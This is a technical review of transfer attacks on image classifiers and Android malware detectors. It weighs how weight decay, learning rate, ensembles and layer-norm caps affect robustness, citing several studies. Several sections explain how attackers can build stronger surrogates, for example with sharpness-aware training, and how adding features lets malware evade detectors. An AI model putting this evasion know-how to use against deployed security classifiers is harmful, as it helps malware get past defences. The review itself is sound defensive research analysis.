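The tests included an attacker with limited knowledge, who knew the features and the type of classifier but had to train a surrogate on separately collected data. As this attacker changed more features, the bounded detector's detection rate fell more slowly than that of ordinary Drebin. The same was true against an attacker with full knowledge, and limiting the weights only slightly reduced detection of unmodified malware. An attacker can use a surrogate to learn which features matter most, but this knowledge is less useful when the weights are spread evenly.

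### Weight decay's return, without a surrogate

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues wrote that weight decay "appears superior to adversarial training" because it stays stable over a wider range of settings and reduces all generalisation errors. Their evidence came from logistic classifiers that distinguished threes from sevens and from a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with about 185,000 parameters.

None of their attacks optimised a perturbation on a surrogate model. Most were white-box, and another swapped pixel values at random. With 26% of the values swapped, the small network with weight decay was 63.1% accurate, compared with 31.7% for a much larger adversarially trained network. But random swaps don't follow any model's gradient, so they can't test for weaknesses that two models share.

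One comparison isolates the effect of weight decay on the small network, since both versions also had adversarial training. Weight decay helped modestly against a 20-step white-box attack with an L-infinity budget below 16/255, usually raising accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The largest gain was 6.8 points, at a budget of 5/255. Above 16/255, the version without weight decay did better, although its accuracy was only about 15%.

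The closest experiment to a transfer test was a hand-designed attack on the logistic classifiers. It set the pixels with the largest positive and negative weights in models trained with adversarial examples or an L1 penalty to their maximum value in the test images. Changing about 20 pixels was enough to reduce an adversarially trained classifier to guessing. The classifier with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust, but so was one with no defence. Both may have withstood the attack only because their most important pixels were elsewhere.

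A guarantee against white-box attacks also covers transferred perturbations, but a gain in white-box accuracy doesn't show how much protection remains under transfer. Much of the gain disappeared in later experiments by Demontis and colleagues.

### Low transfer between almost identical settings

In *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning* (2018), Chen and Vorobeychik tested more directly whether regularisation blocks transfer. They trained versions of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with different penalties, and computed perturbations with DeepFool. They concluded that differences in regularisation are a barrier to transfer. They use "target" for the network on which the attacker computes the perturbation, which is usually called the surrogate.

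But transfer was also low between networks with L2 parameters of 5 and 4.999999. These settings differ by one part in five million, too little to make one network meaningfully simpler than the other. Chen and Vorobeychik also used a setting of 4.9999999. Most networks train in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds that number to exactly 5, so the third network would have been the first network retrained.

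If differences in regularisation blocked transfer, perturbations should have passed easily between these networks. Retraining is a more likely cause, and Chen and Vorobeychik considered it. A new training run can start from different random weights and present the images in a different order, and even a tiny numerical difference can grow over thousands of steps. Each network then has weaknesses the others lack, which makes their gradients less aligned.

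DeepFool makes the effect of imperfect alignment much worse because it stops almost as soon as the surrogate's label changes, usually with a perturbation only about 2% longer than needed to reach the boundary. If the target's boundary is equally far away and both models are roughly linear, the perturbation crosses it only when the alignment is above $1/1.02$, or about 0.98. Two equally regularised networks could therefore share much of their weakness and still show almost no transfer in this test.

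The low transfer rate alone doesn't show how much of the failure to transfer is due to retraining and how much to short perturbations. Amplifying the perturbation helps separate the two causes, since extra length can compensate for imperfectly aligned gradients but not for gradients at right angles. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to think that choosing an unusual L2 parameter protects a defender.

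### A fairer comparison

Demontis and colleagues avoided unequal perturbation lengths by letting each attack use its full budget, whatever its surrogate. For models with curved boundaries, they also started the search from both the original image and a point between it and an image of the opposite class, which made the attack less likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type of model to tell eights from nines. For the linear SVM, the penalty on the weights, relative to the loss on the data, was 10,000 times as strong in the strongly regularised version. The ratio was 100 for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and 10 for logistic regression and for ridge classifiers, which fit the labels by penalised least squares. The neural networks had weight decay of 0.01 or none. All these models misclassified between 1% and 3% of clean digits,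 so a failure to learn the task does not explain why the strongly regularised versions were robust.

The experiment ran ten times with different splits of the data, and each time the surrogate and the target had separate training images. For each type of model, a binomial test compared how often one version did worse with the 50% expected by chance. If the same version is worse in all ten repetitions, the two-sided p-value is 0.002, and if it is worse in nine, the p-value is 0.02.

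The tests did not compare how well strongly and weakly regularised targets resist transferred perturbations, which matters most to a defender. Weakly regularised targets failed more often under white-box attack, and perturbations from strongly regularised surrogates transferred better than those from weakly regularised ones. Both differences had p below 0.01 for all five types.

The table lists the published error rates for each combination of surrogate and target at an L2 budget of 2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each cell gives the percentage of errors first for the weakly regularised target, then for the strongly regularised one.

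| Target model | White-box attack | Average of ten surrogates | Most effective surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 100 → 79 | 56 → 40 | 80 → 70 |
| Logistic regression | 100 → 98 | 57 → 55 | 82 → 81 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 → 100 | 68 → 62 | 89 → 87 |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 81 → 66 | 31 → 27 | 58 → 53 |
| Neural network | 90 → 73 | 43 → 37 | 69 → 60 |

All five regularised targets did better on average under transfer, including when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training images. But the gains were small except for the linear SVM, whose two versions differed most in regularisation. The two-point gain for logistic regression could easily be chance, because the published rates are averages with no measure of spread. For a security decision, the most effective surrogate is a fairer test than the average, and against it no model gained more than ten points.

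The gains also depended on the size of the perturbation. With a budget of 1, the linear SVM's average error fell from 18% to 9%, while the neural network's rose from 8% to 9%. With a budget of 5, perturbations from three of the strongly regularised surrogates caused every SVM, logistic, ridge and neural-network target to misclassify practically all the digits, regardless of how the defender had trained it.

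Limiting the capacity of random forests did not protect them. Forests have no weights to shrink, so Demontis and colleagues limited tree depth instead, comparing a maximum depth of eight with unlimited depth. Both versions got about 53% of digits wrong at a budget of 2, averaged over the surrogates. Depth made no difference because a shallow tree can have thresholds just as fragile as a deep tree's. One tree, for example, classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

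### The attacker can regularise too

Attackers can use weight decay too, and their perturbations transferred better when they applied it to the surrogate model. With a budget of 2, perturbations from the weakly regularised linear SVM made the targets misclassify 22% of digits on average, compared with 69% for the strongly regularised one. For neural-network surrogates, weight decay raised the figure from 56% to 66%.

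Demontis and colleagues gave both surrogates the same perturbation budget in the transfer tests, so the effect of longer perturbations seen in the 2013 table does not fully explain this advantage. The regularised surrogate did better because its gradient was a more reliable guide to other models. Strongly regularised models did need longer perturbations to fool them. On one sample digit, fooling the weakly regularised linear SVM took a perturbation of length 0.45, and fooling the strongly regularised version took 1.7.

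Two linear SVMs show what happens when the attacker and the defender each choose how strongly to regularise.

| Surrogate | Target | Gradient alignment | Errors at a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly regularised | Weakly regularised | 0.14 | 27% |
| Weakly regularised | Strongly regularised | 0.35 | 11% |
| Strongly regularised | Weakly regularised | 0.32 | 80% |
| Strongly regularised | Strongly regularised | 0.88 | 70% |

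Strong regularisation helps the defender whichever surrogate the attacker uses. But regularising the surrogate helps the attacker far more, so the error rises from 27% to 70% when both models are regularised. An experimenter who gave both models the same training settings and compared only the first and last rows would therefore conclude that weight decay makes models easier to fool, although comparisons with a fixed surrogate show the opposite.

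The alignment figures fit the linearised formula, in which the damage depends on both the norm of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient. Weakly regularised SVMs trained on different samples had almost unrelated gradients, even though the task and algorithm were the same. Strong regularisation removed most of the part of the gradient that was specific to each model, so the target's remaining sensitivity was much easier to predict from a surrogate.

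The white-box gain overstated how well strong regularisation protected the linear SVM against transferred perturbations. With a budget of 1, strong regularisation cut the white-box error about fivefold, from 96% to 19%. Perturbations from the strongly regularised surrogate fooled the weakly regularised target on 28% of digits and the strongly regularised target on 14%, so the transferred error only halved.

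In slides for a 2019 talk, Demontis and colleagues gave average input-gradient sizes of 0.16 for a weakly regularised Gaussian-kernel SVM and 0.08 for a strongly regularised one. Estimating how much less damage a transferred attack would do to the strongly regularised model also requires the gradient alignment.

### Stronger protection for malware detectors

The second test used the Drebin collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 features that best separated the two classes and trained the same types of model, with slightly different settings for the neural networks and the shallower random forest. The attacker could add features to a malicious app but not remove any, because removing code might stop the malware from working. The researchers measured the share of 1,000 malicious apps that escaped detection when each detector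 wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

With up to ten added features, regularised targets again did better for all five types. The arrows mean the same as before, and the numbers are the percentages of malicious apps that escaped detection.

| Target model | White-box attack | Average of ten surrogates | Most effective surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 100 → 56 | 71 → 23 | 85 → 38 |
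| Logistic regression | 97 → 90 | 58 → 44 | 77 → 61 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 → 92 | 25 → 18 | 80 → 45 |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 73 → 34 | 22 → 15 | 33 → 27 |
| Neural network | 83 → 65 | 41 → 30 | 60 → 50 |

The protection was much larger than on digits. When both linear SVMs had weak regularisation, 83% of the apps evaded detection, compared with 38% when both had strong regularisation. The attack may explain part of the difference from digits, because an attacker who can add only a few features needs a target with a few very large weights, which strong regularisation discourages. The 2017 detector removed the same weakness by limiting every weight directly.

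The regularised models were worse at detecting unmodified malware, though. The neural network missed 11% of it with weight decay and 5% without, while the Gaussian-kernel SVM missed 8% with regularisation and 5% without. With only five added features, these extra misses outweighed the benefit of regularisation, and slightly more malware escaped the regularised models on average.

The advantage also shrank as the attacker added more features. When the attacker could add up to 30, the most effective surrogate got 99% of the apps past the weakly regularised linear SVM and 90% past the strongly regularised one. Strongly regularised surrogates still transferred better on average, with p-values of 0.02 for logistic regression and neural networks and below 0.01 for the rest.

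Stronger regularisation sometimes made the ridge classifier easier to evade. The weakly and strongly regularised versions both missed 8% of unmodified malware. When the attacker used the strongly regularised linear SVM to choose up to 30 features to change, 16% of the apps evaded the weakly regularised ridge classifier and 25% evaded the strongly regularised one. The rate also rose, from 14% to 20%, when the attacker used the regularised Gaussian-kernel SVM, and from 13% to 19% with the regularised neural network.

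A likely reason is that regularising the ridge classifier aligned its gradient more closely with that of the linear SVM surrogate, raising the cosine between them from 0.03 to 0.12. The cosine is only a rough guide when the attacker adds a few features instead of following the whole gradient, but across all the malware models its correlation with the ratio of transferred to white-box success was 0.69. In the white-box test with five added features, the same regularisation cut the share of apps that escaped detection from 99% to 34%.

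## Does weight decay protect deep image networks as well?

Weight decay did not protect the deep image networks that Zimmer and Karame tested. With the default amount, a single network withstood practically none of the transferred perturbations. With almost no weight decay, it withstood about a quarter of them, though its clean accuracy dropped from 95% to about 88%. The attacker in these experiments always trained surrogates with default settings, so the gain may not hold against an attacker who copies the defender's settings.

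### Ten ordinary surrogates

Zimmer and Karame's main target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They held back a fifth of the training images for validation and stopped training early if results on those images stopped improving. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell towards zero along a cosine curve. In each series of experiments, they changed one setting and left the others at their defaults. Weight decay ranged from 0.000001 to 0.01, with a default of 0.0005. Each published figure is an average over three training runs.

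The attacker used the Common Weakness attack (Chen et al., 2024) with ten surrogates and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The attack computes one perturbation against all the surrogates together and looks for a region of inputs where their losses are high and roughly flat, because a perturbation at a narrow peak is less likely to transfer.

The table gives the percentages for a single network on 1,000 test images. The last column is for the attack with 500 queries.

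| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88 | 16 | 27 |
| 0.000002 | 88 | 27 | 28 |
| 0.000004 | 87 | 41 | 26 |
| 0.000008 | 89 | 18 | 23 |
| 0.00001 | 88 | 18 | 25 |
| 0.00002 | 89 | 17 | 29 |
| 0.00004 | 93 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | 94 | 1 | 32 |
| 0.0005 (default) | 95 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 93 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.008 | 84 | 8 | 16 |
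| 0.01 | 79 | 11 | 16 |

The peak of 41% is probably due to chance, because weight decay this light has almost no effect. Over 200 epochs the optimiser takes about 62,600 steps at an average learning rate of about 0.05, and momentum makes the total effect of each step ten times as large. At the default setting, weight decay alone would shrink the starting weights almost to zero. At 0.000004 it would shrink them by only 12%, and across the five lightest settings by 3% to 27%. Training is therefore similar at those five settings, yet robust accuracy ranges from 16% to 41%. The average, 24%, is a better estimate of the robust accuracy of a single network trained with almost no weight decay.

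The middle of the table can't show a moderate benefit or harm from weight decay, because the attack succeeded on at least 99% of images between 0.0001 and 0.002, a twentyfold range around the default. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) had already fooled a normally trained ResNet-18 on 88% of images at this budget, using a simpler attack and only one surrogate. A smaller budget would have made differences between ordinary settings easier to see.

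### The learning rate has a larger effect

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised a single network's transfer robust accuracy from 0% to 48%, while its clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. At a learning rate of 0.001, transfer robust accuracy was 31% and clean accuracy was 89%.

With batch normalisation, the effective learning rate depends on the product of the nominal learning rate and the weight decay strength. Zimmer and Karame's tables allow a rough check of this, because some pairs of runs have the same product but different learning rates and decay strengths.

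| Product, relative to the default | By lowering weight decay: clean / robust | By lowering the learning rate: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 93 / 5 | 93 / 1 |
| 4% | 89 / 17 | 92 / 5 |
| 0.8% | 87 / 41 | 87 / 39 |
| 0.2% | 88 / 16 | 84 / 49 |

The two methods agree loosely in the first three rows, allowing that the 41% may be a lucky result, but they differ in the last. Once weight decay is negligible, reducing it further changes nothing, but lowering the learning rate continues to slow all of training. The theory also assumes that training lasts long enough for the growth and shrinkage of the weights to balance, which can't happen at such low products. This would explain why weight decay had a smaller effect than the learning rate.

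Momentum and batch size followed the same pattern. Larger batches, which mean fewer and less noisy updates, raised a single network's robust accuracy from 0% at the default batch size of 128 images to 27% at 2,048, where clean accuracy was 91%. Lowering the momentum didn't help when only one network was used.

### Networks trained on separate data

Zimmer and Karame also combined three, five or seven networks by averaging their scores. Their deep ensembles, in which every member trains on all the data from different starting weights, were barely safer than one network. The best weight decay setting gave about 27%, averaged over all ensemble sizes including the single network.

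Ensembles whose members trained on separate parts of the dataset did much better. With a weight decay of 0.000002, they averaged about 65% robust accuracy, at 77% clean accuracy, but results varied widely with ensemble size. The next table gives clean accuracy, then transfer robust accuracy, for ensembles whose members each received a random share of the images.

| Weight decay | Three members | Five members | Seven members |
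|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 84 / 62 | 78 / 67 | 74 / 66 |
| 0.0002 | 91 / 35 | 86 / 64 | 78 / 67 |
| 0.0005 (default) | 92 / 6 | 89 / 48 | 85 / 63 |
| 0.002 | 92 / 1 | 91 / 3 | 89 / 14 |

These ensembles provide the best evidence that weight decay makes deep networks easier to fool, because their robust accuracy at the default decay is not near zero. In the three-member ensemble, cutting the decay from 0.0005 to 0.0002 raised robust accuracy by 29 points and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Quadrupling the decay in the seven-member ensemble raised clean accuracy by four points but cut robust accuracy from 63% to 14%. The effects went in the same direction when Zimmer and Karame distributed the classes unevenly among the members.

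With seven members, though, most of the protection was already present at the original weight decay. Reducing the weight decay almost to zero raised robust accuracy by three points and lowered clean accuracy by eleven.

Splitting the data may work partly by reducing regularisation. In a seven-member ensemble, each network has a seventh of the images, so over the same number of epochs it takes about a seventh as many steps and weight decay is applied fewer times. When Zimmer and Karame reduced the batch size from 128 to 32, which quadruples the number of steps, the seven-member ensemble's robust accuracy fell from 66% to 11% while its clean accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, so training on separate data was not enough to protect it. Smaller batches also make each step noisier, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of steps or the noise mattered more.

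The improvement of "up to 64%" in the paper's abstract comes from a three-member ensemble of this kind, whose robust accuracy rose from 2% at the two highest learning rates tested to 66% at a rate of 0.001. The default rate gave 7%, so the improvement over the default was 59 points.

### Queries, ImageNet and a second architecture

Under query attack, the effect of lowering the learning rate reversed. Robust accuracy fell from 26% at the default rate to 13% at the lowest rate for a single network, and from 48% to 20% for the three-member ensemble with separate data.

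Zimmer and Karame report the same reversal for weight decay, but their single-network figures don't show a clear one. With weight decay between 0.000001 and 0.002, robust accuracy fluctuated between 23% and 34%, and it dropped only at the heaviest settings, where clean accuracy also collapsed. Random variation is nearly as large. The default configuration appears once in each of the four series of experiments, and its robust accuracy against query attacks was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. Against transfer attacks, the five-member ensemble with default settings scored between 38% and 48% across the four series.

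The reversal is clearer in ensembles with separate data. With seven members, reducing weight decay from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowered query robust accuracy from 48% to 34%. Clean accuracy also fell 14 points, from 88% to 74%. Much of the loss in robust accuracy could therefore come from images that the ensemble no longer classified correctly even without an attack.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Zimmer and Karame varied only the learning rate, so they did not test whether less weight decay helps. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised transfer robust accuracy from 11% to 21%, but clean accuracy fell from 69% to 56% and query robust accuracy fell from 34% to 23%. The direction matches CIFAR-10, but the defender loses more clean accuracy than they gain in transfer robust accuracy.

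Another experiment used a different architecture, MobileNetV2, in a five-member ensemble with unevenly divided data. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.004 raised transfer robust accuracy from 12% to 64% and reduced clean accuracy from 88% to 79%. This experiment also varied only the learning rate.

### Tuning for both attackers at once

Defenders rarely know which kind of attack to expect, so Zimmer and Karame searched for settings that resist both transfer and query attacks. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to try 100 combinations of the four settings for each type of model. The best single network had 87% clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks. It used a weight decay of 0.00002, a learning rate slightly above the default, and batches eight times the default size.

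Light weight decay was not essential, since the best five-member ensemble with evenly divided data used a decay of 0.005, ten times the default, with a learning rate of only 0.0017. It reached a robust accuracy of 62% against transfer and 44% against queries, with 87% clean accuracy. All four recommended configurations have a lower product of learning rate and weight decay than the default, ranging from a third to less than a hundredth of it. This again suggests that weight decay matters here through its effect on the speed of learning rather than on the size of the weights.

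The robust accuracies of these configurations are probably somewhat too high. The search selected them for their robust accuracy, which favours lucky runs, and the results come from the same kind of attack that guided the selection.

### Is it only underfitting?

A network that hasn't learned its task properly could seem robust for trivial reasons. For example, a network that labels every image as a cat would score 100% under Zimmer and Karame's printed formula. In practice they probably counted only correct answers, since robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy in any of their tables. This holds even for a MobileNetV2 ensemble with only 46% clean accuracy, which had a robust accuracy of 43%.

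A less trivial version of the objection is that poorly trained networks respond to different features than well-trained surrogates do, so perturbations crafted on the surrogates do not fool them. The tables support this in part. No single network with more than 93% clean accuracy had a transfer robust accuracy above 2%. But a comparison of three single networks with the same clean accuracy shows that lower accuracy alone did not make a network robust.

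| Changed setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate lowered to 0.0002 | 84 | 49 | 15 |
| Weight decay raised to 0.008 | 84 | 8 | 16 |
| Momentum raised to 0.99 | 84 | 4 | 17 |

All three networks lost eleven points of clean accuracy, but only the first became much harder to fool with transferred perturbations. It was trained with a lower effective learning rate, while the other two were trained more aggressively or with a heavier penalty. How a network underfits therefore matters more for its resistance to these perturbations than how much it underfits.

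Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that the gradients of less regularised networks no longer line up with those of smooth surrogates. Their measurements of gradient alignment support this explanation for the learning rate, but for weight decay it rests on analogy.

Training time is another possible cause. The recommended configurations stopped after 41 epochs on average, compared with 186 for the default settings. If the cosine schedule was still set for 200 epochs, the learning rate at epoch 41 would have been 90% of its starting value, and the network would have missed the long final phase of small steps that the surrogates complete. Stopping all the networks at the same epoch, or running them all to the end, could separate the effect of training time from that of the settings.

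### When the attacker chooses the weight decay

An attacker who suspects that the defender has reduced weight decay can do the same. Zimmer and Karame never tested this.

Gubri and colleagues instead varied the surrogate and kept the targets fixed. Their ten CIFAR-10 targets had different architectures but the same weight decay, 0.0005. They trained ResNet surrogates of three sizes with seven strengths of weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.005, and measured how often perturbations made on these surrogates fooled the targets. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the attack worked best at 0.0005, the value used for the targets.

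This fits Zimmer and Karame's results better than it may seem to, because the alignment between two gradients is the same whichever model belongs to the attacker. If a surrogate with very light decay aligns poorly with ordinary targets, a target with very light decay should align poorly with ordinary surrogates, and perturbations should transfer badly in both directions. The same reasoning applies to heavy decay. Robust accuracy in their experiments did rise slightly at decay values of 0.008 and 0.01, but those networks had lost so much clean accuracy that the comparison is hard to interpret.

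The smallest surrogate, ResNet-18, is an exception, because it worked better with a lighter decay than the targets'. Gubri and colleagues suggest that lighter regularisation helps a small network imitate the complexity of the larger targets. By the symmetry argument, a ResNet-18 target with lighter decay should be easier to fool, and ResNet-18 is the network that Zimmer and Karame defended. The two findings are compatible if the attacker's advantage occurs at moderately light settings such as 0.0001, where Zimmer and Karame's targets still failed almost every time.

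The ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 results have two possible explanations, with different consequences for a defender. Perhaps surrogates work best when their settings match the target's. An attacker could then train new surrogates with very light decay and recover much of the lost success. Or perhaps a weight decay of 0.0005 produces good surrogates for any target, because researchers chose it as a default for its high accuracy. In that case a lightly regularised target would keep its advantage even against an attacker who knew its settings. Gubri and colleagues' targets all had the same weight decay, so their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

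Results from small models give some support to the second reading. When Demontis and colleagues attacked weakly regularised SVMs, a surrogate that was also weakly regularised did far worse than a strongly regularised one. If deep networks behave the same way, an attacker would gain little by copying the defender's light weight decay, but could still defeat the defence with a well-chosen surrogate.

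The missing test would train targets and surrogates with the same several strengths of weight decay and try every pairing. It would take little extra computation, because Zimmer and Karame's attacker already trains ten networks. Attackers could give each of the ten a different weight decay and compute one perturbation against all of them, so they would not need to guess the defender's setting.

### Surrogates in flat regions

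Training surrogates whose loss is flat helps attackers more than adjusting weight decay does. The training loss is flat if small changes to the surrogate's weights barely affect it, and sharp if they raise it quickly.

Gubri and colleagues studied early stopping, which attackers already knew made surrogates work better. A surrogate's success jumped just after the learning rate dropped, then declined as training continued. When they moved the drop to epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. The sharpness of the loss fell abruptly at the same moments, then slowly rose again. They concluded that long training leads a network into narrow holes in the loss, where what it has learned is too specific to transfer.

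Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, avoids such holes directly. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t + \rho\,u_t) + \lambda\theta_t\right), \qquad u_t = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)\rVert_2}$$

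Ordinary weight decay, the term $\lambda\theta_t$, remains in place. Gubri and colleagues found that the best surrogates needed a distance $\rho$ six to eight times the usual distance. The table shows the average rate at which perturbations from a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled ten targets, at a budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, full length | 56% | 18% |
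| Standard, stopped at the best epoch | 70% | 20% |
| SAM with a large $\rho$ | 86% | 49% |

SAM doubles the computation needed for training. The surrogate's accuracy matched standard training on CIFAR-10 and was about one point lower on ImageNet, so accuracy can't account for the gain. Stronger weight decay did not bring the same benefit, so regularisation does not always make a better surrogate.

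Zimmer and Karame's attacker also looked for flat regions, but only when choosing the perturbation, and used surrogates with standard training. Gubri and colleagues found that the two kinds of flatness complement each other. On ImageNet, RAP, an attack that seeks flat regions of the input, succeeded 26% of the time with a standard surrogate and 56% with a SAM surrogate. A defender who relies on light weight decay would therefore face a stronger attack than the one in Zimmer and Karame's tests. However, Gubri and colleagues' targets also had standard settings, and no result yet shows how well attacks made with SAM surrogates work against a lightly regularised target.

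### Smooth surrogates can still point the wrong way

A smoother surrogate isn't always better. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why adversarial training on very small perturbations produces surrogates whose attacks transfer better than those from standard surrogates, while training on larger perturbations makes attacks transfer worse.

Their explanation involves both smoothness and alignment. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point near each training image. If the clean image is already at a local minimum of the loss, the extra loss at the worst point is about

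$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input and $\varepsilon$ is the training budget. Adversarial training thus penalises curvature, and more strongly at larger budgets. In their measurements, small budgets already removed most of the curvature, and larger ones could remove little more. Alignment with normally trained targets, meanwhile, kept falling as the budget grew. At first the surrogate gains more from smoothness than it loses in alignment, and later the balance tips. They attribute the loss of alignment to the perturbed training images, which shift the training data away from the natural images that the targets learned from.

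Zhang and colleagues then compared other ways of training surrogates. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 4/255, given as the percentage of perturbations that fooled each target.

| Surrogate training | ResNet-50 target | DenseNet-121 target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54 | 71 |
| Heavy CutMix (pasting parts of images into others) | 14 | 15 |
| Adversarial training | 59 | 65 |
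| Penalty on the input gradient | 62 | 64 |
| Penalty on the input Jacobian | 74 | 84 |
| SAM | 76 | 89 |
| SAM with the Jacobian penalty | 83 | 92 |

Penalizing the input gradient smooths the surrogate, but perturbations made on that surrogate fooled DenseNet-121 less often than those made on a standard one. SAM, which acts on the weights, smooths the loss over inputs less than input penalties do, but it keeps the surrogate's gradients better aligned with those of other models. Combining SAM with an input penalty gave the best results.

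The ranking also depends on the data. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the Jacobian penalty beat SAM. At a budget of 8/255, attacks using the penalty fooled DenseNet-121 87% of the time, compared with 73% for SAM. The combination again did best, at 94%.

Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation does carry over from weights to inputs, but they call the effect "marginal and unstable". This weakens the argument that Zimmer and Karame build on, which assumes that a loss that is flat with respect to the weights is also smooth with respect to the input. On that assumption, weaker regularisation of the weights makes the loss curve more sharply with respect to the input, which an attacker perturbs. Zimmer and Karame did observe more curvature at lower learning rates, so the link holds at least there.

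### Why small models behaved differently

The small-model experiments of Demontis and colleagues differ from Zimmer and Karame's in several ways that could account for the opposite results.

| Difference | Small models | Deep networks | Has anyone isolated its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What weight decay changes | Mostly the learned function itself | Mostly the effective learning rate, through batch normalisation | Not for transfer |
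| Surrogates | Strongly and weakly regularised | Default settings only | In small models only |
| Clean accuracy | Nearly constant on digits | 79% to 95% | Partly, through settings with equal accuracy |
| Attack at ordinary settings | Many perturbations fail | Almost none fail | No |
| Task | Two digits, or malware | Ten classes of photographs | Only for the learning rate |

The choice of surrogates is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, the strongly regularised SVM was the safer target whichever surrogate the attacker used, so testing only with strongly regularised surrogates would not have reversed their result.

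Batch normalisation is a more plausible cause. In both studies, a lightly regularised target seems less aligned with ordinary surrogates, which helps the defender. In the SVMs, strong regularisation removed that advantage but made the classifier so much less sensitive that the target was still more robust to transferred attacks. Shrinking the weights of a batch-normalised layer doesn't reduce its sensitivity, so a defender who drops weight decay there may gain the misalignment without making the network much more sensitive.

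The query results are consistent with this. A query attack depends on the target's sensitivity, not on its resemblance to a surrogate. As Zimmer and Karame reduced a single network's weight decay from the default almost to zero, its query robust accuracy stayed between 23% and 34%, while its transfer robust accuracy rose from zero to about a quarter. The network had apparently become less like the surrogates without becoming much more or less sensitive. However, an attack limited to 500 queries measures sensitivity only roughly, and measuring the gradient's norm and alignment directly in the same networks would give better evidence. Repeating the experiment on networks without normalisation layers would test the explanation, because weight decay could then reduce their sensitivity as it did in the SVMs.

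## Do networks with bounded layer norms share more adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples transfer more often between networks when the spectral norm of every layer is capped. Whether the cap protects a target from an outside attacker depends on the attacker's surrogate. In the LOTOS experiments, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that 81% of the adversarial images made with an uncapped surrogate fooled an uncapped target, while 61% fooled a capped one. Capping the target made no difference when the surrogate had the same cap.

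### Three networks under one cap

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues capped the layer norms in their groups of three CIFAR-10 networks with FastClip, which regularly brings each layer's largest singular value back down to the limit during training. They computed the perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within the budget. Each group gave six surrogate-target pairs. They averaged the results over three groups with different random starts.

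A tighter cap on layer norms raised both each network's robustness and the conditional transfer rate, with or without batch normalisation. The researchers consider the networks without it the cleaner test, because batch normalisation makes the cap less accurate.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), a thesis by the study's first author, measured how much batch normalisation weakens the cap by attacking single ResNet-18 networks with 50 steps of white-box PGD.

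| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 94.8% | 22.2% |
| Capped at 1, with batch normalisation | 95.3% | 24.5% |
| Capped at 1, without batch normalisation | 92.1% | 41.4% |

When the cap on a convolutional layer fell, the spectral norm of the following batch normalisation layer rose and cancelled much of the effect. Capping the two layers as one unit kept clean accuracy at 94.6%, but accuracy under the same attack was still only 25.0%.

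The attack fooled about 73 of every 100 images on the uncapped network, 71 on the capped one with batch normalisation and 51 on the capped one without. If 60% of the successful perturbations transferred between uncapped networks, capped networks with batch normalisation would share more failures only if their conditional transfer rate exceeded 62%. Without batch normalisation, the rate would have to exceed 86%. The second comparison is rougher, because the uncapped network had batch normalisation and the capped one did not.

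### How many images does the attack fool?

A defender who trains only the target needs a different comparison, in which the surrogate stays the same and the target changes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran this comparison with separately trained surrogates and networks without batch normalisation. The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage of the images that the target classified correctly before the attack. The last column is for targets that were also trained with the LOTOS penalty.

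| Surrogate | Uncapped target | Target capped at 1 | Capped target with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 19.3 | 39.0 | 43.8 |
| Capped at 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
| Capped at 1.2 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| Capped at 1 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| Capped at 0.8 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18.5 |

The targets were ensembles of three networks, but single networks were about as robust. Averaged over uncapped surrogates and surrogates capped at 1, robust accuracy was 16.1% for one uncapped network and 16.4% for an ensemble of three. With a cap of 1 on the target, the figures were 26.2% and 26.4%.

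Capping the layer norms of the target alone doubled its robust accuracy against an uncapped surrogate. But when the target and surrogate both had a cap of 1, the attack fooled 86% of the images, compared with 81% when neither was capped.

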